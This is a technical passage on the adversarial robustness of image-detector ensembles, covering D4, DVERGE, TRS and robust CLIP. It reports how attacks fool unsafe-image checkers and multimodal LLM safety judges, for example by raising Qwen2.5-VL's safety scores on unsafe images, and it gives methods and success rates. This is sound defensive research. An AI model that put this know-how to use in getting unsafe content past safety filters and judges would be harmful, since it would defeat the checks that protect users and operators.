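Networks that examine the same picture can all learn the same fragile patterns, even if their architectures differ. Philippon and Gagné made the members of their ensemble less alike by giving each one a different task. A designer can also give each member different data from the picture, so that no two members can use the same pattern. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues did this for detectors of AI-generated images in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection* (2022). They called the ensemble D3 and tested it mainly on faces made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator. They renamed it D4 in a 2023 revision and applied it to images from diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion.

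### How D4 divides an image

D4 first applies the discrete cosine transform, which represents a picture as a sum of wave patterns, ranging from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. This gives one number per frequency, and together these numbers contain the same information as the pixels.

The designers then rank the frequencies by how exploitable they are. They attack a detector without limiting the size of the change, and for each frequency they multiply the change by the detector's gradient. A high average of this product over many images means that changes to that frequency contributed heavily to fooling the detector.

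The ensemble's members receive the ranked frequencies in rotation. In an ensemble of four, the first member gets the frequencies ranked 1st, 5th, 9th and so on, and the second gets those ranked 2nd, 6th, 10th and so on. Each member receives a full-sized spectrum with the other members' frequencies set to zero. Without the rotation, one member could get most of the exploitable frequencies and be easy to attack.

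Each member is a small convolutional network trained on adversarial images. Hooda and colleagues analyze both a majority vote and a rule that flags an image if any member does, but in the 2022 experiments the ensemble averaged its members' raw scores.

Dividing the frequencies among detectors works because different frequencies carry redundant evidence. Many generators enlarge a small internal image step by step, which leaves a grid-like pattern throughout the spectrum. In the 2022 tests, about 3% of the frequencies were enough to detect GAN-made faces almost perfectly, and about 6% are enough for diffusion images. Pixels are less redundant, and four detectors that divided them had a joint AUROC of 0.938 on unaltered faces, compared with 0.9995 for four that divided the frequencies.

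Ordinary detectors may also use different frequencies. *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) reports that different detectors focus on clearly different frequencies, but two ordinary detectors could still share some, which D4 rules out.

### Fewer directions that fool every member

Because the detectors in D4 use separate frequencies, their gradients are perpendicular on every image, which training for diversity can encourage but not guarantee. Hooda and colleagues use this property to count the perpendicular directions in which a change of length ε fools the whole ensemble.

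Take n equal members, each with a gradient of length ‖g‖, and let γ be the increase in loss needed to fool one. Under the any-flag rule, a change r must satisfy r·gⱼ ≥ γ for every member j. Adding these conditions gives

r·(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) ≥ nγ.

Because the gradients are perpendicular, the squared length of their sum is n‖g‖². Putting this sum into the bound for a single detector gives

k ≈ ε² × n‖g‖² / (nγ)² = ε²‖g‖² / (nγ²).

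If one member has 100 adversarial directions, four members share 25.

An attacker needs only one of the 25 directions. Their number grows with the square of the budget, so doubling the budget brings it back to 100. This agrees with the √n rule for perpendicular gradients, under which an attacker needs twice as large a change to fool four members as to fool one. Having fewer directions mainly hinders an attacker who must find one by trial and error. An attacker with full access can follow the sum of the gradients to a shared direction, so the bound gives more reason to expect protection against black-box attacks than against white-box ones.

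The comparison also measures the ensemble against one of its own members, not against a detector that uses the whole spectrum. Like the single-detector bound, it assumes that the loss changes linearly.

Hooda and colleagues also state a bound for budgets that limit the change to each value separately, such as 8/255. This bound has n² in place of n, which would reduce 100 directions to 6. The larger reduction appears to be a mistake, because an attacker could use the full budget against every member at once, as with two checkers that respond to different pixels. In a real image, though, the limit applies to pixels, and the members do not use separate pixels because every pixel contributes to every frequency.

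### White-box tests on generated faces

The 2022 paper tested the ensemble on GAN-generated faces of 128 by 128 pixels, against attackers with full access to every member. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the four-member ensemble with ranked frequencies had a robust accuracy of 100%, compared with 0% for an adversarially trained detector that used the whole spectrum.

The result changed when the researchers ran one of the gradient attacks for longer. The table gives robust accuracy at the same budget.

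| Steps in the attack | One detector, whole spectrum | Two members, ranked frequencies | Four members, random frequencies | Four members, ranked frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 0% | 2% | 49% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |

Robust accuracy was still falling at 1,000 steps, so 61% is an upper limit on the best ensemble's robust accuracy. Results from short attacks can be misleading, because the two-member ensemble had a perfect score under a short attack but failed almost completely under a longer one.

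Another result suggests that the standard test was too weak. At 4/255, an attack that uses no gradients fooled the best ensemble on 3% of images, while the 50-step gradient attacks fooled it on none. The gradient attacks use more information, so they should do at least as well. Hooda and colleagues argue that their gradients are not misleading, partly because black-box attacks did no better than white-box ones, but in this case the black-box attack did slightly better.

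The apparent gain was also much larger than separate inputs can explain. If four equal members have perpendicular gradients, fooling the ensemble should take only twice the change needed to fool one member. Yet the whole-spectrum detector got only about 8% of the images right at 1/255, while the best ensemble withstood the 50-step attacks at 16/255.

Part of the difference comes from the individual networks. Those trained on half or a quarter of the frequencies were harder to fool, on average, than the network trained on all of them, perhaps because each had fewer fragile frequencies to learn. Networks trained on an eighth of the frequencies showed no further gain, so Hooda and colleagues expect little benefit from using more than four members. Much of the remaining difference is probably because the 50-step attacks were weak.

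### Black-box tests on diffusion images

The revision claims robustness only to black-box attacks and did not test white-box attacks on the diffusion detector. In its main experiment, each of six attacks could query the detector 50,000 times per image, on 100 images. The researchers compared D4 with EnsembleDet and ARDD, two earlier ensembles that combine different architectures. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six attacks.

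| Detector | Attack success |
|---|---|
| EnsembleDet | 77%–100% |
| ARDD | 90%–100% |
| Ensemble of different architectures, with adversarial training | 18%–97% |
| One whole-spectrum detector, with adversarial training | 6%–93% |
| D4 | 0%–28% |

An attacker can choose the attack that works best, so the highest success rates matter most. By that measure, combining different architectures gave almost no protection, and adversarial training helped little. *CARE* reported a similar result on computer security tasks, where two query attacks fooled all but one of the ensembles at least 96% of the time.

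The experiment does not show how much of D4's advantage comes from separate inputs. Its members also had adversarial training, so comparing it with EnsembleDet or ARDD trained without it mixes the two effects. The whole-spectrum detector is a better comparison because it had adversarial training too, but it is only one network. The experiment lacks an ensemble of four adversarially trained networks with D4's architecture that all use the whole spectrum. The closest substitute is the adversarially trained ensemble of different architectures, and its highest figure was no better than the single network's. Extra networks alone therefore probably do not explain the drop from 93% to 28%. The separate inputs probably account for much of it, either by making the members' weaknesses differ or by making each member harder to fool.

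A 28% success rate is useful to an attacker who needs only one image to pass. If attempts on different images succeed independently, an attacker with five images has an 81% chance of getting at least one through. Those five attempts would take 250,000 queries, which an operator could notice or prevent by limiting submissions. The 28% rate could rise with more queries, and because it comes from only 100 images, it is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

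D4 also does somewhat worse on unaltered images. Average precision, which measures how well a detector's scores rank generated images above real ones, fell from 98% to 93%. It fell further on unfamiliar material, to 78% in one setting and as low as 59% on images from generators that were not in the training data. An operator who keeps the false-positive rate fixed would therefore miss more unaltered generated images in exchange for D4's resistance to attacks.

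### Whether unsafe content can be divided

An output checker judges what a picture shows, and the evidence for this may be spread unevenly across the frequency spectrum. Findings about frequencies can also depend heavily on the task. *Frequency Bias Matters* (2025) notes that findings from classifying natural images do not directly carry over to detecting generated ones, and there is no reason to expect transfer in the other direction to be easier.

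Hooda and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 is closer to a safety check than their other experiments, because recognizing animals and vehicles also depends on what a picture shows. A network's accuracy fell as it received fewer frequencies or fewer pixels. In a white-box test with 50-step attacks, a four-member ensemble had a robust accuracy of 59.8% at a budget of 1/255, compared with 1.7% for one network. The ensemble's robust accuracy fell to 1.2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. The researchers suspect that choosing better features would improve these results.

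Results on CIFAR-10 may be too pessimistic because its pictures are small. A quarter of the frequencies in a 32 by 32 color picture is 768 numbers, compared with 196,608 in a 512 by 512 picture. That might be enough data to recognize a nude person in the larger picture.

Giving each detector a different region of the picture would work only for some content. A body that fills the frame would be visible in every quarter, but a neo-Nazi tattoo might appear in just one. Only the detector that received that quarter could flag the picture, so an attacker would need to fool only that detector. Dividing the picture by frequency avoids this problem because each frequency corresponds to a wave pattern that extends over the whole picture, but every detector must still be able to recognize the tattoo from its share of the frequencies.

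Training could be a harder obstacle. CLIP was trained on whole pictures, and its embedding may be much less informative when three quarters of the frequencies are missing. An operator might have to retrain the encoder for each checker, which would take far more data than training a small classifier on top of it. A sensible first experiment would be to train one checker on a quarter of the frequencies and measure its miss rate on unaltered images at a fixed false-positive rate. If that miss rate is high, an ensemble of four is unlikely to be worth building.

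Altering the whole picture in a different way for each detector is easier, but it does not make the detectors rely on different information. A rotated picture still contains nearly all of the original's fragile patterns, so detectors trained on different rotations can learn the same ones. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested ensembles of this kind with adaptive attacks and concluded that they did not provide the expected robustness.

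Hosted generators already have some detectors that receive entirely different inputs. Changing the pixels cannot fool a classifier that reads only the prompt, and an output checker that receives only the picture is unaffected by the prompt's wording. But the user still chooses the prompt, and a picture uploaded to a platform usually comes without one.

### Training members to have different weaknesses

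If the evidence cannot be divided among the detectors, a designer can give each one the whole image and train them to rely on different patterns. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) did this by using each ensemble member's mistakes to train the others.

DVERGE starts with two unrelated training pictures, such as one of a truck and one of a dog. It changes the truck picture slightly until an inner layer of one member responds almost as it does to the dog. The picture still looks like a truck, but that member tends to classify it as a dog. The other members then train on this picture with the label "truck," which discourages them from relying on the pattern that misled the first. Each member takes its turn in both roles. Adversarial training instead trains a network on images that fool that same network, which pushes it to stop relying on fragile patterns altogether. With DVERGE, each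 member can still rely on some fragile patterns, as long as they differ from the other members' patterns.

The method greatly reduced transfer between networks. Yang and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them at a budget of about 8/255. Of the images that fooled one network, 3% to 6% fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for the method of Pang and colleagues. But Yang and colleagues describe the ensemble's robustness to white-box attacks as "still quite low," since the training gives the networks different weaknesses without removing them.

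A joint attack can fool several networks together even when attacks transfer poorly between them. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three DVERGE members, which have different weaknesses, and found that under their stronger attack an average of only 14.9% of the members were right about an image. When at least one of the three is right, the share for that image is at least a third, so at most 44.7% of the images can have had a member that was still right. At least 55% therefore fooled all three. These are errors in object recognition, but the same kind of joint failure would defeat the any-flag rule.

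*TRS*, the method that trains for smoothness as well as perpendicular gradients, penalizes each pair of members during training by

a × |cos(g₁, g₂)| + b × max(‖g₁‖ + ‖g₂‖),

where a and b set the weight of each part. The first part is smallest when the gradients are perpendicular. The second uses the longest gradients found anywhere within a small distance of the training picture, so that the members are smooth around the picture and not just at it. The table compares the robust accuracy that *TRS* reports for five training methods on CIFAR-10. Budgets of 0.01 and 0.02 are about 2.5 and 5 brightness steps.

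| Training method | One-step attack, 0.02 | 50-step attack, 0.01 | 50-step attack, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Perpendicular gradients only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS, smooth only at the training pictures | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

DVERGE did best against the one-step attack, but TRS did best against attacks with more steps. According to the paper, this is because DVERGE mainly protects against changes along the gradient, while TRS makes the members smoother in every direction. Requiring smoothness only at the training pictures, rather than also around them, cut robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 50.5% to 15.7%.

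TRS also resisted attacks transferred from models outside the ensemble better than other methods did. The attacker used ordinary ensembles as surrogates to make 18 versions of each image, and succeeded if any version was misclassified. With changes limited to 0.06, or about 15 brightness steps, TRS classified more than 25% of the images correctly, while every other method scored below 6%.

Even the better white-box figures are probably too high, since Yu and colleagues found that testing with standard attacks overestimates the robustness of such ensembles. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that none of the members they examined, which were trained by DVERGE, TRS and the method of Pang and colleagues, was robust on its own. For ensembles that choose a member at random, their attack beat the standard one with all three training methods, by large margins with DVERGE and TRS.

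Neither DVERGE nor TRS worked well for detecting generated faces. In 2022 tests by Hooda and colleagues, an ensemble of four detectors trained with DVERGE had a robust accuracy of 21.5% against a 50-step attack with a perturbation size of 8/255, and 0% against a 1,000-step attack. TRS performed poorly even on unaltered faces, probably because training on frequency inputs did not converge to a good solution. A method that works on small photographs of animals and vehicles may therefore not work for a different kind of detector.

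More recent ensembles do not always try to give their members different weaknesses. *FeatDistill* (2026) trains an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images on pictures from many generators, on blurred and noisy copies, and on adversarial images. It aims for an embedding that changes little when a picture is damaged. This may make the detectors more robust, but it gives no particular reason to expect their remaining weaknesses to differ.

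Yang and colleagues also combined DVERGE with adversarial training in ensembles of five networks. The combination was more accurate on unaltered pictures than adversarial training alone and resisted transferred attacks better, but it was less robust to white-box attacks with larger budgets. They attribute the lower robustness to the networks' limited capacity, because a network that learns more of the fragile patterns has less room for robust ones. If an operator's networks have a fixed size, making them more different can therefore make the ensemble easier to defeat with a joint attack.

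## Adding a member that is hard to fool on its own

Under the any-flag rule, a single member that an attacker cannot fool would stop an unsafe image, however weak the others are. An operator who cannot give the members different weaknesses could instead look for a member with few weaknesses.

### How well single checkers resist

Qu and colleagues attacked seven unsafe-image checkers one at a time, with full access to each and a budget of 0.01. The table gives robust accuracy under two of their attacks. PGD (projected gradient descent) follows the gradient for up to 100 steps, while DeepFool searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The figures cover both misses and false alarms.

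| Checker | PGD, real images | PGD, generated images | DeepFool, real images | DeepFool, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 17.0% | 11.5% |
| MultiHeaded | 0.1% | 0.1% | 32.1% | 15.7% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.9% |
| LAION NSFW detector | 0.1% | 0.0% | 42.3% | 32.5% |
| NudeNet (older classifier) | 0.0% | 0.3% | 9.2% | 8.2% |
| LLaVA (judge) | 71.2% | 58.7% | 45.8% | 46.9% |
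| InstructBLIP (judge) | 47.2% | 56.5% | 16.3% | 32.4% |

PGD fooled the five conventional checkers on almost every image, so none of them could be the hard-to-fool member against an attacker with full access. It failed to fool the two vision-language judges on 47% to 71% of images.

Qu and colleagues conclude that judges are the most robust checkers and NudeNet the least. Their ranking averages results across four kinds of alteration, including random noise, which fools almost no conventional checker. But an attacker would use whichever alteration works best, and under that kind of attack NudeNet is no worse than the checkers built on CLIP. The judges' robust accuracy is then at most 47% for LLaVA and 32% for InstructBLIP.

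### Why the judges may be weaker than they look

With the same budget and maximum number of steps, PGD was much stronger than DeepFool against every conventional checker but weaker against both judges. PGD therefore cannot have found all of the judges' errors, and DeepFool may have missed some too.

Judges are hard to target with these attacks because they answer in text instead of giving a score that an attack can push across a threshold. Qu and colleagues used a language model to classify each answer as safe, unsafe or uncertain. Pushing a judge away from its original answer might have produced an irrelevant one, so they pushed it toward a chosen answer, such as "unsafe." A judge can word the same verdict in many ways, so an attack that aims for one wording may miss others that are easier to produce.

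They also fine-tuned LLaVA on labeled images, none of them adversarial, to make a checker called PerspectiveVision. It kept a robust accuracy of 92.6% and 88.6% against PGD on two sets of images. Learning the task better may have made the model's verdicts harder to change, but the attack may also have been less suited to the model's new answers. An attack designed for the fine-tuned model could distinguish between these explanations.

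Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, designed an attack for judges. They tested it on general-purpose models that rate an image's safety from 0 to 100, using the larger perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacker had full access to the model and knew the question put to the judge, but could change only the image.

When asked a short question, Qwen2.5-VL gave a set of unaltered unsafe images a mean safety score of 27.9. An older attack, which tries to make the model describe a harmless scene, raised the score to 48.8, and Wang and colleagues' new attack raised it to 83.3. They attribute the older attack's limited effect to its optimizing the image to produce a particular text when the judge is asked for a verdict. Their attack targets the visual evidence behind the verdict and does not depend on how the judge phrases it.

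A mean score sets a lower limit on the miss rate. If an operator releases every image that scores above 50, blocked images score at most 50 and released images at most 100, so a mean of 83.3 requires at least two-thirds of the images to pass.

Replacing the short question with a detailed safety policy helped, but the mean score still rose from 11.2 to 54.9. With the short question, LLaVA's scores rose only from 78.1 to 80.3, because it had already rated the unaltered unsafe images as fairly safe. A robust member is of little use if it misses too many unaltered images. The same version of LLaVA did best in *UnsafeBench*, where the robustness test included only images that it had judged correctly.

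Judges trained for safety also fail under strong attacks. Shi and colleagues altered harmless images to look unsafe and fooled four such judges 70–81% of the time at 8/255, without knowing what text would accompany the image. When the accompanying text was one they had used to make the alterations, success rose to 92–99%. Ordinary image processing gave limited protection. For Llama Guard 3 Vision, JPEG compression reduced success from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing reduced it to 61.4%. These are false positives, so the rates for unsafe images altered to look safe could differ.

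Keeping a judge closed makes it harder to attack but does not make it robust. Wang and colleagues made images to raise the scores given by a small version of Qwen2.5-VL, then tested them on a larger version. Mean scores rose by 3.6 to 11.4 points on the larger model and by 8.7 to 14.3 points on the small one. The scores rated image quality, not safety.

A judge can also share an encoder with another member, as LLaVA may with a checker built on CLIP. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) argues that an attacker can design images to fool an open vision encoder, then use them against any system that contains it.

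### A robust version of CLIP

Training the encoder itself to resist alterations has produced better results. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used a method called FARE, which needs no labels. Let φ₀ be the original encoder, φ the new one, x an image and δ an alteration. Training adjusts φ to make

max ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

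as small as possible, where the maximum is over all alterations within 4/255. The new encoder thus learns to give an altered image nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. Because the embeddings remain compatible, the robust encoder can replace CLIP in existing systems, including vision-language judges.

Croce and colleagues tested encoders on detecting pornography, a task that real output checkers perform. Their detector used 1,500 labeled reference images: 500 safe, 500 pornographic, and 500 in a buffer class for borderline pictures. It gave each new image the class of the reference image with the most similar embedding. The attacker had access to the encoder but not the reference images, and could change an image by up to 8/255, twice the limit used in training.

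| Encoder | Unsafe images detected, unaltered | Unsafe images detected, altered |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| DreamSim, DINO only | 92.8% | 19.6% |
| DreamSim, three encoders | 95.6% | 5.4% |
| Robust DINO | 84.4% | 67.1% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.2% | 75.0% |

DreamSim is an ensemble of two versions of CLIP and one of DINO, an encoder trained on images without captions. It was the best detector of unaltered unsafe images but failed on nearly all the altered ones. A DreamSim model that uses only DINO did better on the altered images. This was partly because it was stricter, accepting 72.2% of unaltered safe images compared with 88.6% for the ensemble.

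The way DreamSim combines its encoders may explain why adding two of them did not help. It joins their embeddings into one vector and measures a single similarity. If the three embeddings have equal norms, the cosine similarity of two joined vectors is the average of the three separate similarities. A large change in two members can then outweigh the third, as it can when scores are averaged. An any-flag rule would have let each encoder block the image on its own, but Croce and colleagues did not test DreamSim that way.

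The robust training method also matters. A version of CLIP trained with labeled ImageNet photographs recognized only 32.2% of unaltered pornographic images with one transformer architecture. A version trained with FARE on the same architecture recognized 94.8%, and 74.4% under attack.

A checker trained on adversarial images is not necessarily robust to new ones. Muneer and Woo (2025), in *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web*, built a detector that checks the prompt and image together. The MMA-Diffusion attack succeeded 80% to 85% of the time against three other filters, but only 3.8% against theirs. However, they had used the same attack to make adversarial examples for the training data, and they did not report an attack designed against the finished detector.

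### Combining the robust detector with LAION's

Croce and colleagues then combined their robust CLIP detector with LAION's under the any-flag rule. This test had no buffer class, so the robust detector's figures differ from those above.

| Detector | Unsafe images flagged, unaltered | Unsafe images flagged, altered | Safe images accepted, unaltered | Safe images accepted, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
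| LAION | 99.6% | 28.2% | 98.2% | 13.1% |
| Robust CLIP | 98.4% | 82.8% | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| Both, any-flag | 99.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 9.3% |

The pair flagged 91.0% of the altered unsafe images. For this figure, the researchers attacked the two detectors separately rather than jointly, and counted an unsafe image as caught if at least one of the two attacks failed.

This method can give a lower bound on the ensemble's robustness. To get past the any-flag rule, one altered image has to fool both detectors. If no change within the budget can make the robust detector miss a particular picture, no joint attack within that budget can get the picture past the pair. A joint attack can succeed only on pictures for which each detector, taken alone, can be fooled. For any number of members, let aᵢ be the share of unsafe images on which an attacker can fool member i, and let b be the share on which the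 attacker can fool every member, perhaps with a different change for each. Then

robust accuracy of the ensemble ≥ 1 − b ≥ 1 − aᵢ for every member i.

An any-flag ensemble is therefore at least as robust on unsafe images as its most robust member. It can be more robust, because b counts pictures that need incompatible changes to fool different members.

In this test, when each detector was attacked separately, LAION's failed on 71.8% of the unsafe images and the robust one failed on 17.2%. Both failed on 9.0%, compared with the 12.3% expected if the failures were independent. LAION's detector withstood the attack aimed at it on nearly half of the images on which the robust detector failed, so the pair did better than the robust detector alone.

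### What remains when the attacker knows more

The bound holds only if each member was tested against the strongest possible attack. If the separate attacks missed some changes that would have fooled a member, the true b may be larger than the measured one, and a joint attack could bring the ensemble below 91.0%.

The attacks in this test missed some images on which LAION's detector can be fooled. The attacker had LAION's copy of CLIP but did not know the small classifier on top of it. When Croce and colleagues attacked the complete detector with full access, its robust accuracy fell from 28.2% to 0% at the same budget. Every unsafe image then counts as one on which LAION's detector can be fooled, so b equals the robust detector's own failure rate of 17.2%. The lower bound falls from 91.0% to 82.8%, which is what the robust detector achieves alone.

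Even 82.8% may be too high, because the attacker had not seen the reference images. Tests on a different task, judging which of two pictures is more similar to a third, give some reason to trust the robust encoders. Increasing the attack from 100 steps to 1,000 did not lower a robust CLIP model's accuracy at 4/255, and an attack without gradients found no further errors. But these tests do not cover the pornography detector, its reference images or the larger budget.

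A mathematical proof of robustness would remove the need to find the strongest attack. LipSim, another image-similarity model in the study, has such a proof for changes of limited total length, but the two versions tested detected only 61.6% and 65.8% of unaltered pornographic images, and about 26% of those altered at 8/255. A guarantee for such a weak detector would add little to the ensemble's lower bound.

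If full access makes LAION's detector useless, keeping it in the ensemble still causes more safe images to be rejected. The pair accepted 89.6% of unaltered safe images, compared with 92.2% for the robust detector alone and 98.2% for LAION's alone. LAION's detector remains useful against unaltered images and less informed attackers, but an operator concerned mainly with full-access attacks might do better to use only the robust detector and make it stricter, up to the pair's false-positive rate. Croce and colleagues did not test this.

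The robust member doesn't protect against changes that make safe images look unsafe either, since the attacker can target the weakest detector. The pair accepted only 9.3% of altered safe images. When the attacker had full access to LAION's detector, that detector's robust accuracy on safe images also fell to 0%, so an attacker could make the pair block all of them.

When every member is vulnerable, testing each one separately guarantees little about the ensemble. PGD fooled the Stable Diffusion filter, MultiHeaded, LAION's detector and NudeNet on nearly every image. If an attacker can fool each of them on every unsafe picture, b is 100% and the lower bound on the ensemble's robust accuracy is 0%. The ensemble could still stop pictures for which no single change fools all four, but only a joint attack can show how many. Adding a fifth checker with the same vulnerability leaves the bound at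 0%, while adding one that truly withstands attack on 80% of unsafe images raises it to at least 80%.
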